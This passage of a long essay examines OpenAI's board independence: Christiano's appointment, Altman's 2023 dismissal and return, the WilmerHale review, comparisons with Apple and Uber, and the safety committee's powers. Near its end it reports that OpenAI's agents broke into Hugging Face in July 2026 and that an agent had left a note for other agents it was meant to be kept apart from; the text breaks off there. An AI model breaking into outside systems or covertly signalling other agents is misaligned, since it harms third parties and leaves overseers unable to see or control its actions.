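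A more specific worry was that Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, when it was asking departing staff to promise not to disparage it. Staff who broke the promise could lose their shares in the company. In replies that appear to be his, Christiano said that he had signed the standard agreement, had never said so publicly, and owned no OpenAI equity. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was releasing most former employees from the promise. Such agreements would weaken a director's power to resign in public, so any board should make sure that a new director is free of them and that the appointment letter doesn't contain another.

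Christiano's government work raised separate questions. Financial News reported that he had left his job as head of the agency that tests AI models, and that some people suspect companies of hiring such officials to influence regulation. He was actually head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). The institute's director was Elizabeth Kelly, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Some staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment, according to anonymous sources cited in VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*.

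Christiano had not fully left the government when he joined OpenAI's board. The Foundation called him a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his website also lists an advisory post there. The Foundation said he would recuse himself from all government matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Federal law probably required much of this, because it generally bars government employees from matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. But NIST last updated its public profile of him in April 2024, so the profile does not confirm the advisory post or the recusal.

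If he keeps to the recusal, he can't go easy on OpenAI in a government test. But the government also loses his help with evaluations, which is most of what he was known for there. The agency was in a poor position to lose that help. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the agency had a budget of $10 million, no permanent leader and a new name, and had stopped publishing its research.

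The recusal also can't change the appointment's effect on other officials, who now know that an AI company they test for the government may later offer them a board seat. As with Anthropic's trustees, a waiting period between the two jobs would reduce the temptation to go easy on the company. This is a reason to change the rules for officials, but it is little evidence of whether Christiano will stand up to Altman.

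### What directors need once they are seated

Even well-chosen directors remain part-time. *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, a 2016 research review by Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and colleagues, concluded that outside directors at large companies can seldom monitor management continuously. Directors have demanding jobs elsewhere, meet rarely, and know much less about a complicated business than the people who run it. Such a board needs other people to do much of the monitoring, and those people have to answer to the directors.

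The UK Corporate Governance Code, which Britain's Financial Reporting Council last revised in 2024, is a useful starting point. Companies in the main categories of the London stock market must follow its provisions or explain publicly why they haven't. The code doesn't bind American AI companies, but they could copy it.

Directors most need direct access to safety staff, because nobody else can tell them that a summary is wrong. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on the subject. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed their lawsuit to proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million. At an AI company, the head of safety should meet the directors without the chief executive and send them the original test reports. The chief executive should need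 the directors' consent to dismiss the head of safety or cut that person's pay. European banking law gives similar protection to a bank's head of risk.

Directors also need a lawyer and analysts who don't work for management. American law requires listed companies to pay for any independent lawyers and advisers the audit committee needs, and a committee responsible for AI safety could have the same right. Two or three full-time analysts with access to the raw test results would spend more hours on the board's work than eight directors combined. The lawyer should have handled dismissals before. Directors who start looking for a lawyer in the week of a crisis may get poor advice, as Sutskever reportedly thought OpenAI's board did.

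Under Provision 13 of the British code, the chair should meet with the outside directors without executives present. Provision 12 adds a senior independent director, usually called a lead independent director in the United States, who acts as a go-between for the other directors and, at least once a year, leads a meeting without the chair to judge the chair's performance. The code includes this role even though the chair should also be independent on appointment, because an independent chair can become close to the chief executive later. The senior independent director should be able to call a meeting, add to its agenda and hire a lawyer without anyone's permission.

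If management refuses a request from the directors, such as a further test or a copy of a memo, it should give its reasons in writing within a few days, because a spoken refusal is easy to soften or forget. Written reasons could later help someone suing the company, as lawyers may point out, but a manager who wouldn't want a court to read the reason should probably reconsider the refusal. The code requires something similar of directors. Under Provision 8, the minutes should record any concern about the company's management that the board cannot resolve, and an outside director who resigns over one should explain it in a written statement for the board.

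Employees need a safe way to reach the directors too. Provision 6 calls for a confidential channel, anonymous if the employee wishes, and regular board review of the reports. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. A quarterly report could come too late for a release due next week, so urgent complaints should go straight to an outside director. The company must also not punish former staff for speaking, as OpenAI threatened to do in its old exit agreements.

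Finally, directors need terms that the chief executive can't cut short. Provision 18 puts every director up for re-election each year, which makes sense when dispersed shareholders elect the board. But a founder who controls the votes can use each election to punish dissent. A single term of about six years, with no renewal, would leave a director with little to gain from pleasing the chief executive. It would also keep a poor director in place for longer, so whoever made the appointment should be able to end it for stated reasons, such as missed meetings or a serious breach of duty, but not for disagreeing with the chief executive. The company should also promise to pay the legal costs of directors who are sued over their work, including after they leave.

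All of these arrangements can survive on paper after they have stopped working.

| What directors have | A sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|
| Access to safety staff | The chief executive's office approves the slides first |
| Their own lawyer and analysts | Nobody has used the budget for a year, or the lawyer also works for management |
| Meetings without executives | The directors never ask for anything afterwards |
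| A lead independent director | This person has never changed an agenda |
| Written reasons for refusals | Every refusal cites "commercial sensitivity" and nothing else |
| A protected route for complaints | The board sees only the number of complaints, or a company of thousands reports none |
| Secure terms | Critical directors keep leaving early to "pursue other commitments" |

A chief executive may reasonably object that a board with its own staff will start to run the company, or that managers will become guarded if anything they write might reach the directors. Adams and Ferreira's model gives some support to the second worry. The board can limit the damage by letting its analysts request information but not instruct employees. It can agree these rules when it hires the chief executive, who will take them as an accusation if the board introduces them during a dispute.

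## When a dismissed chief executive returns

A chief executive who returns after being dismissed has more power than before. Everyone at the company knows that the board tried to remove this person and failed, and the directors who tried are usually about to leave. The agreement that brings the chief executive back also determines who will supervise them, and the board has to negotiate it when its own position is weakest. OpenAI's directors had about four days to negotiate theirs in November 2023.

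### The dismissal and the revolt

At noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors told Altman that they were dismissing him. OpenAI (2023) announced at once that a "deliberative review process" had found him not consistently candid with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The directors gave no example. They also removed Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, from the board. They expected Brockman to stay on as the company's president, but he resigned within hours.

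The four directors had told almost nobody that they planned to fire Altman. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learned only the night before that she would be interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reports that the directors expected Altman to fight back with enormous resources, so they acted as soon as they had a majority, which Sutskever had long awaited. The surprise kept Altman from stopping the vote, but it left the board with an unprepared interim leader and an incredulous staff.

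By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that hiring OpenAI's team and matching the pay and shares they would have given up would have cost about $25 billion. On Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman.

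By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Employees who threaten to resign normally risk being out of work, but according to the letter, Microsoft had promised everyone a job. The signatures therefore show how much bargaining power Altman had, but they are weaker evidence of whether the staff thought he was honest.

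After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the only directors still resisting Altman's return. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so three votes were just enough for a majority. If one more director had given in, the board would have deadlocked two to two.

### What the directors got for their consent

No investor could vote the three directors out, and Altman could not return to OpenAI without the board's agreement. But he could take the staff to Microsoft, and the directors might then control a company that had lost the people who made it valuable.

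Altman's side at first wanted every director to resign, according to Platformer. By holding out for a few days, the board kept D'Angelo in his seat, won the departing directors some say in choosing their successors, and secured an agreement that the new board would commission an independent investigation. In return, Altman became chief executive again, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board.

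The directors had agreed on a new board of only three members, D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who would appoint up to six more. Most of the future board was therefore undecided. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on the larger board. Microsoft soon became a non-voting observer.

### The messages of 21 November

On Tuesday, the day of the deal, Altman discussed the new board with Microsoft's executives while Shear negotiated with the remaining directors, according to text messages shown at the 2026 trial. Altman told the executives that things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five. Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had a settled place, and the other places were still open.

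Altman asked whether one possible director would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". GeekWire published an unredacted version of the thread, which includes the names of several people they discussed. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out that Gordon had ties to Amazon. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their links to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

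The executives suggested or praised about a dozen other people, most of them current or former business leaders. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, recommended a former Disney executive, Anne Sweeney, as "solid, thoughtful, calm". Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Scott jokingly offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself. In the exchanges that GeekWire describes, the executives considered candidates' ties to Microsoft's competitors, but nobody asked about their ties to Altman.

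Altman then proposed a smaller board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would be chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into his dismissal. Smith worried about Summers, whom he called smart but "mercurial", and warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry". Smith may have expected Taylor to support Altman and D'Angelo to oppose him, which would give Summers the deciding vote.

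Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the state of the negotiations. He added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent him Summers's number. OpenAI announced the agreement later that night, with the three directors Altman had proposed.

### WilmerHale's review

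Taylor and Summers, who formed the committee overseeing the investigation, interviewed several law firms. On 8 December they chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a few hundred words.

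| Published finding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board | What Altman had done to lose the directors' trust |
| The board's announcement accurately recounted its decision and reasons | Whether Altman had in fact misled the directors |
| The dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or partners | Whether the directors could rely on what Altman told them about such matters |
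| The board acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond | Whether a slower process would have reached a different decision |
| The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal" | Whether keeping him was wise |

WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement honestly described why it had acted, but this doesn't mean the board's criticism of Altman was correct. The last finding also applies a standard that boards don't normally use, which is whether the chief executive's conduct made dismissal unavoidable. A board may replace a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing compels it to, so a review that uses this standard will clear many people whom a careful board might still replace.

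The criticism of the old board's process is fair. Its members did not give Altman a chance to respond, and they did not expect his dismissal to destabilise the company. But an open inquiry would have given him time to organise the same resistance while he was still in charge. The board could have reduced that problem by hiring investigators and agreeing on a temporary leader before telling him about the inquiry.

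*Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the investigation produced no written report that could fill the gap. Taylor has said that oral briefings made one unnecessary. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, explained that legal privilege protects a law firm's findings and that publishing them generally isn't in a company's interest. That is a good reason to keep parts of a report private, but a weaker one for not writing it, since directors who join later cannot read an oral briefing.

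People who had something to say about Altman may also have held back. Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a Washington Post report in which one person interviewed for the review said the lawyers offered no way to share information confidentially. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors after the review was over, on the day it published the results.

The same announcement put Altman back on the board, less than four months after he lost his seat. It also named three new directors: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Taylor said the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Until that day the board had only three members, two of whom had overseen the review.

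### Two readings of the return

Critics object that Altman helped choose both his supervisors and his investigators. He proposed all three directors and wanted Taylor to handle the investigation. He also checked names with the company's largest investor, whose objections GeekWire likened to a "shadow veto". McCauley later testified that when the old board considered Taylor for a seat, she worried he would defer to Altman. In an ordinary year, a nominating committee that allowed a chief executive this much influence would have failed at its job.

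Altman's defenders can point out that the new board was not made up of his friends. D'Angelo had just voted to dismiss him, and Smith thought Summers might end his career at OpenAI. Taylor was not only Altman's idea. The old board had talked to him about a seat earlier in 2023, and the staff letter also proposed him, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Altman also temporarily gave up his own seat. Mowshowitz, who doubted that the investigation was genuine, still found no known strong ties between Altman and the three directors who joined in March.

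The defenders' best evidence is that D'Angelo was supporting Altman by March, even though he had read Sutskever's memo and heard the other directors' complaints about what Altman told them. He may have concluded that the complaints were exaggerated, or he may have still believed them but thought that another dismissal would destroy the company. His vote is consistent with both explanations, and he has not published his reasons.

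Nadella's defence is less convincing. He testified that Altman and other insiders had sought his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reports that he also rejected suggestions that Microsoft had pressed the board to reinstate Altman. The board had the legal right to ignore Microsoft. But Microsoft had offered to hire the entire staff, so even without a threat, directors trying to keep them could hardly appoint someone Microsoft strongly opposed.

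The number of interviews shows that WilmerHale worked hard, but it is little evidence that the review was independent. The main weakness was that Taylor and Summers, who supervised it, had gotten their seats in a deal with the man under review. The judge in the Oracle case had a full report from the committee, but outsiders have almost nothing to examine here, so they can't judge whether Taylor and Summers were biased.

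The critics are therefore right about the process, though the defenders have part of a case when they point to the people it put on the board. A returning leader with this much influence could have obtained a far friendlier board. Altman accepted Summers, which suggests that the directors' resistance had some effect.

### What the trial decided

The messages and much of the testimony became public through Musk's lawsuit, but the verdict did not settle either argument. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026), Musk alleged that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust created by his $38 million in donations and had unjustly enriched themselves. His claim that Microsoft had helped them failed along with the claim about the trust.

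Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected the advisory jury's verdict, but she adopted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Her decision also defeated Musk's attempt to have Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, one of the remedies listed in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk said he would appeal. The trial had covered only three of his dozens of claims.

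The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). The claims did not cover whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023 or whether the directors who replaced them were independent. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Former directors and executives testified that he had been untruthful. Anyone assessing the dismissal can use this sworn testimony, but no court has decided whom to believe.

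### Apple in 1997

Steve Jobs left Apple, which he had co-founded, in 1985, after the board sided with its chief executive, John Sculley, and took away Jobs's operating role. His case differs from Altman's because he had been Apple's chair, not its chief executive. He came back as an adviser after Apple agreed in December 1996 to buy his company NeXT. In July 1997, the board forced out the chief executive, Gil Amelio, and turned to Jobs.

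Apple was losing about $1 billion that year, and Jobs already had a job he liked at the film company Pixar, so he could walk away much more easily than the directors could let him go. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Steve Jobs* (2011), Jobs wanted to keep employees from leaving by lowering the price at which they could buy shares under their options. When the directors proposed to study the idea first, he threatened to leave, and they gave in. He then demanded that nearly all of them resign, and they agreed.

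Only two directors stayed: Gareth Chang and Edgar Woolard. Woolard, a former chief executive of DuPont, had led the effort to recruit Jobs. The new directors included Jobs himself; Larry Ellison of Oracle, one of his closest friends; and Bill Campbell, a former Apple executive.

Apple's stockholders did extremely well out of this. The company made a profit of $309 million in its next financial year and later became one of the most valuable in the world. The directors who resigned had presided over Apple's decline, and keeping them would have been hard to justify. Apple's case is therefore an argument for letting a returning leader choose the board, at least when the main danger is bankruptcy.

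The board's oversight of Jobs was less impressive. Isaacson writes that Jobs invited Arthur Levitt, a former head of America's securities regulator, to become a director, then withdrew the invitation after reading a speech in which Levitt called for independent boards. In 2006, Apple disclosed that its records showed the board approving a large grant of options to Jobs at an October 2001 meeting that never took place. A special committee found that Jobs had known about or recommended some favourable dates for option grants, but found no misconduct by him. The committee may have been right, but its chair, the former vice-president Al Gore, had joined the board during Jobs's tenure, and investors had to trust a board that Jobs had shaped.

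### Uber in 2017

Uber's board prevented Travis Kalanick, a co-founder, from returning as chief executive. He had resigned in June 2017 under pressure from five large investors, after months of scandals over sexual harassment and other misconduct. The news site Recode reported that he was telling people he was "Steve Jobs-ing it", a reference to Jobs's return to Apple. Kalanick remained a director and could still influence the board's membership, because a year before he resigned Uber had expanded the board from eight voting seats to eleven and let him fill the three new ones. After resigning he took one himself, which left two to fill.

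In August, the venture-capital firm Benchmark sued to cancel the three seats. It alleged that Kalanick had hidden misconduct from investors when they agreed to create the seats. Kalanick denied this. Meanwhile, the board hired Dara Khosrowshahi as chief executive and considered a plan to reduce Kalanick's power. On 29 September, days before the board was due to vote on the plan, Kalanick filled the two empty seats without warning his colleagues. He chose John Thain, a former head of the bank Merrill Lynch, and Ursula Burns, whom Nadella would suggest for OpenAI's board six years later.

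Kalanick lost power despite the appointments. On 3 October the board voted unanimously for a plan that gave every share one vote, ending the extra votes that he and other early shareholders had held. The plan also expanded the board to 17 seats, which reduced his three seats from 27% of the total to 18%. Burns and Thain voted for the plan, but Kalanick did too, so their votes don't show that they would have opposed him. The changes took effect in January 2018 with an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank. Kalanick never became chief executive again and left the board in 2019.

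Uber's directors had advantages that OpenAI's lacked. They found a permanent replacement within about ten weeks, and SoftBank's money gave all sides a reason to settle. More than 1,000 employees had signed a petition for Kalanick's return, but they were less than a tenth of the staff. The company could also carry on without him, as it had all summer.

Before Kalanick resigned, Uber had also hired a law firm to investigate its workplace culture, in an inquiry led by the former US attorney general Eric Holder. The company published 13 pages of recommendations, including one to give some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other people, but did not publish the evidence behind them. Employees could at least check whether Uber followed the recommendations. OpenAI's summary listed governance improvements but included no recommendations from the lawyers about how the board should supervise Altman.

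| | Apple, 1997 | Uber, 2017 | OpenAI, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose new directors | Mainly Jobs | Kalanick chose two, and the board then created six more seats | Altman proposed the first three, with some input from the departing directors |
| Who stayed | Two directors, one of whom had recruited Jobs | Most of the existing board | One of the four who had dismissed Altman |
| Investigation | None | A law firm reviewed the culture, and Uber published its recommendations | A law firm reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a short summary |
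| Leader's own seat | Obtained as part of the return | Never given up | Regained in less than four months |
| Outcome | Returned to power | Did not return as chief executive | Returned to power |

### Terms to settle before a return

The returning chief executive should not propose the new directors. If both sides must accept them, an outsider such as a retired judge can draw up a list of ten candidates, and each side can strike out three. This lets the chief executive block some opponents but not nominate allies. Each candidate should disclose any ties to the chief executive and to the company's main investors before either side strikes out names.

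Directors appointed in a crisis should also have a fixed date for leaving. Bret Taylor said in November 2023 that he intended to step away after the transition, but he still chairs OpenAI's boards. His plans may have changed for good reasons, but a temporary director who might become permanent has a stronger incentive to stay on good terms with the chief executive than one who must leave in six months. The temporary directors should finish the investigation and choose their successors without the chief executive's help.

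At least two of the directors who voted for the dismissal should stay for a year or more. D'Angelo knew the history of the dispute, but he had no ally because he was the only one of the four who stayed. Keeping a director from the old board helps little if that director was the chief executive's main supporter, as Woolard was at Apple.

No one who gained a board seat through the deal for the chief executive's return should run the investigation alone. The agreement should name the investigators and list the questions they must answer. Asking whether the chief executive gave the directors false information, and about what, is better than asking whether the chief executive's conduct required dismissal. Investigators should let the chief executive respond to a draft, because the old board may have been wrong or unfair. They should then write a full report for the directors and a public version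 that leaves out trade secrets and witnesses' names. They should write the public version themselves, because the company has an interest in a flattering summary.

A returning chief executive should rejoin the board only after every new director has read the full report. OpenAI announced the review's results, the new directors and Altman's return to the board all at once. Under a better agreement, the company would fill the other seats first, wait at least six months after the report, and then have the directors vote without the chief executive in the room. New directors need that time to hear from employees and decide what they think of the chief executive.

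People who complained about the chief executive need protection from the day he or she returns. Sutskever was still at OpenAI in March 2024, under the chief executive he had accused of lying. The agreement should bar the company from dismissing or demoting witnesses for two years without the approval of directors who have no ties to the chief executive. It should also release witnesses from any promise not to criticise the company and require the company to pay for a lawyer of their own.

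### What a weak board could still obtain

A board facing the loss of nearly all its staff cannot expect to get everything on this list. It probably cannot stop the dismissed chief executive from influencing the choice of directors, or keep him or her off the board for years. But the chief executive wants a quick deal and has to defend the terms in public. A chief executive who denies wrongdoing will find it awkward to reject an investigation or insist on the right to punish witnesses.

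| Term | Could a weak board obtain it? |
|---|---|
| Protection for people who complained | Very likely, because it costs an honest leader little |
| A written investigation by a named firm | Likely, if the board hires the firm before it resigns |
| At least one director from the old board | Likely, since OpenAI's directors managed it, but a second would be harder |
| No seat for the leader until the new directors have the report | Likely for a few months, but not for years |
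| Publication of the investigators' own summary | Possible, though the company's lawyers will resist |
| New directors chosen without the leader | Unlikely, but the board may get a veto or a neutral list |

These ratings are my judgment from three very different cases, since nobody has studied enough such negotiations to estimate the odds.

The order of events matters as much as the terms. Directors lose their bargaining power when they resign, and their successors can usually rewrite a bylaw or abandon a policy. The old board should therefore carry out as much of the agreement as it can before it hands over, and put the remaining promises into contracts with people who can enforce them.

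Suppose the AI company that rejected Ruth Adler later dismisses her friend, the chief executive, for misleading the directors about a safety test. Nine-tenths of the staff threaten to leave, and the former aviation regulator and two colleagues have three days to negotiate. They give up their demand to choose all the new directors. But before they resign, they hire a law firm under a contract that requires a written report to every director, including those who join later. They also give the firm copies of the evidence so that nobody can delete it.

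The regulator's fellow directors then sign separate agreements with the head of safety and the four engineers who reported the problem. If the returning chief executive dismisses any of them within two years, the company owes that person three years' pay unless the outside directors approved the dismissal. An engineer could enforce the agreement in court even if every director who signed it had left the board. The regulator stays on the board for a year. She will probably lose most votes, but she will receive the report and will know if anyone has changed the questions.

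## Protecting independence in the years after a return

The terms of a chief executive's return lose force over time. Contracts that protect witnesses expire, the last director from the old board retires, and the chief executive can still influence who joins the board next. OpenAI gained a second set of safeguards in October 2025, almost two years after Altman's return, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in exchange for about 20 commitments. Several of these commitments affect whether directors can stay independent of Altman, although the attorneys general weren't trying to address his reinstatement.

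### What OpenAI agreed to

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Delaware and California objected, it kept the nonprofit in control and signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware announced nearly the same terms.

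| Term | What it prevents | How OpenAI could meet it in form only |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the commercial directors, and can remove them | Investors or Altman filling the board | The same people sit on both boards and keep one another in place |
| Most commercial directors are independent | Managers outvoting everyone else | The board judges its own members leniently |
| Only independent directors sit on the audit and risk, pay, and nominating committees | Altman setting his own pay or picking his supervisors | The committees approve whatever management brings them |
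| The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend the commercial board's meetings | One person answering for both safety and revenue | The chair receives the papers but has nobody to check them |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | The chair being the only such director | The Foundation picks a friend of Altman, or someone with no time |
| Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | Directors losing track of which body they are acting for | The company shows them an hour of slides |
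| The attorneys general receive notice of major changes | OpenAI quietly dismantling the other terms | The notice arrives after the directors have made up their minds |

The Foundation's power to appoint directors is the strongest of these terms, but it shares the power to remove them with the commercial company's shareholders. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of campaigners critical of the restructuring, pointed this out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board, currently three of nine directors, in any twelve months.

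Investors could not choose the replacements, but they could remove a director as punishment for delaying a profitable model. Removal would be hard for now. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to be in favour.

The overlap between the boards is a more immediate weakness. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial board. If a simple majority of the Foundation's board can remove a commercial director, at least four of the six votes needed must come from people who sit on both boards and would be voting to remove a colleague or themselves.

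The California agreement requires an independent nominating committee at the commercial company but not at the Foundation, where Altman is a director. Even if the company's committee follows every rule, he could still vote on the final choice of directors, unless the Foundation's own rules prevent it.

The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train the directors, so a company employee helps teach them when to put the Foundation's interests ahead of the company's. A lawyer who works only for the Foundation would be a better teacher and could also advise its directors when the two boards disagree.

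The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move out of the state. It must also warn the state of material changes to the SSC's authority. The attorney general can then object, but can stop the change only by persuading OpenAI or going to court.

California's list does not include a change in the number of votes needed to dismiss the chief executive. Delaware's announcement provides for notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which could include such a change.

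### The SSC's powers, staff and record

On safety and security, OpenAI's SSC and commercial board must follow a stricter standard than for other decisions, considering only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests. The SSC can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the SSC a right to approve the company's safety actions.

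Outsiders can't tell how far that right extends, because neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's authority is public. In a September review (Not For Private Gain, 2026), lawyers and campaigners at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI ask whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If management decides what counts as a safety matter, it can keep a decision from the committee by classifying it as something else.

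The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. A sceptic checking Ruth Adler's board would ask for a release that changed because the directors objected, and by Kolter's account OpenAI has had at least two.

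The public knows little about when or why the committee asked for those delays. Altman's lack of pushback may mean that he accepts the committee's authority, or that the delays were too short to bother him. A demand to hold back a flagship model for three months while a competitor releases its own would be a much harder test of that authority.

The committee has become more independent of Altman since he returned. He and Bret Taylor were members when Kolter joined in August 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement at the time, but both left the next month. The remaining members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four still serve, Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026 brought the committee to five members, three of whom also sit on the commercial board.

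All of them are part-time. The September review found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the SSC oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. At the trial, Taylor said the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and called the commercial company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". This worried the reviewers. His answer is weak evidence about oversight because he had been asked about staff for safety research, but it left out the committee whose job is to check the company's safety work.

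The SSC may have staff whom OpenAI has never announced. If it has none, the reason is not a lack of money. The Foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Ten analysts paid $1 million each would cost 0.006% of that a year.

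The company must also lend the Foundation any staff it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A shortage of staff would therefore be the Foundation's responsibility. It should still hire the analysts itself, because borrowed employees would eventually go back to working under Altman.

### Directors who do business with OpenAI

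The September review found that six of the ten people then on the Foundation's board had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was Altman, who has invested in several of OpenAI's suppliers and partners. The other five were outside directors.

| Director | Tie | What the director could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Good terms from an important supplier |
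| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer | Access to models that Poe offers its users |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres | Returns, if AI companies slow down |
| David Vélez | Runs the bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer | Probably little, since the bank could use another supplier |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer | Probably little, for the same reason |

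All six sit on the commercial board. If all these ties disqualified a director, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would count as independent, fewer than the five needed for a majority of the nine directors. The reviewers rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this term but accepted that it complies on a narrow definition, because Altman is the only director who works for the company, and the agreement leaves the wider judgment to the board.

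I think the reviewers are right to ask for an explanation, but the count of six covers ties to the company, and only some of these give Altman much influence. A bank that buys software can switch suppliers. D'Angelo's tie already existed in November 2023, when Poe was selling access to OpenAI's models, and he still voted to dismiss Altman. Taylor's tie is more serious because his company builds on OpenAI's models and he chairs both boards.

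A stock exchange's tests would probably not settle whether Vince is independent. BNY had revenue of $18.6 billion in 2024, so under the NYSE's 2% limit, it could pay OpenAI up to $372 million a year without disqualifying him.

Independent directors also have to judge deals in which Altman has a personal stake. He holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. His largest stake, about $1.7 billion, is in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine his dealings before OpenAI goes public.

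Directors who review such a deal need to be independent of the other company as well as of Altman. D'Angelo, for example, should stay out of decisions about the chip company Cerebras because he owns shares in it. OpenAI could show how it handles these conflicts by naming the members of its three independent committees. By September 2026, it had not publicly confirmed that the committees existed.

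OpenAI presents its governance as sound and improving. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation credited the attorneys general with strengthening its structure and argued that governance is better with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Appointing a prominent critic of the industry's safety record supports that claim. The announcement did not address directors' business ties or the SSC's staff.

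The company has since let four research groups, including METR, begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangement has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These groups could give the SSC the independent evidence it needs if their findings reach the committee without passing through management first.

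### What the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on new controls. It promised to take the results of the review to the committee when it was complete. The company has published nothing about what the committee knew before the attack.

There were several warnings it could have passed on:

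- On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server, although they were supposed to work separately.
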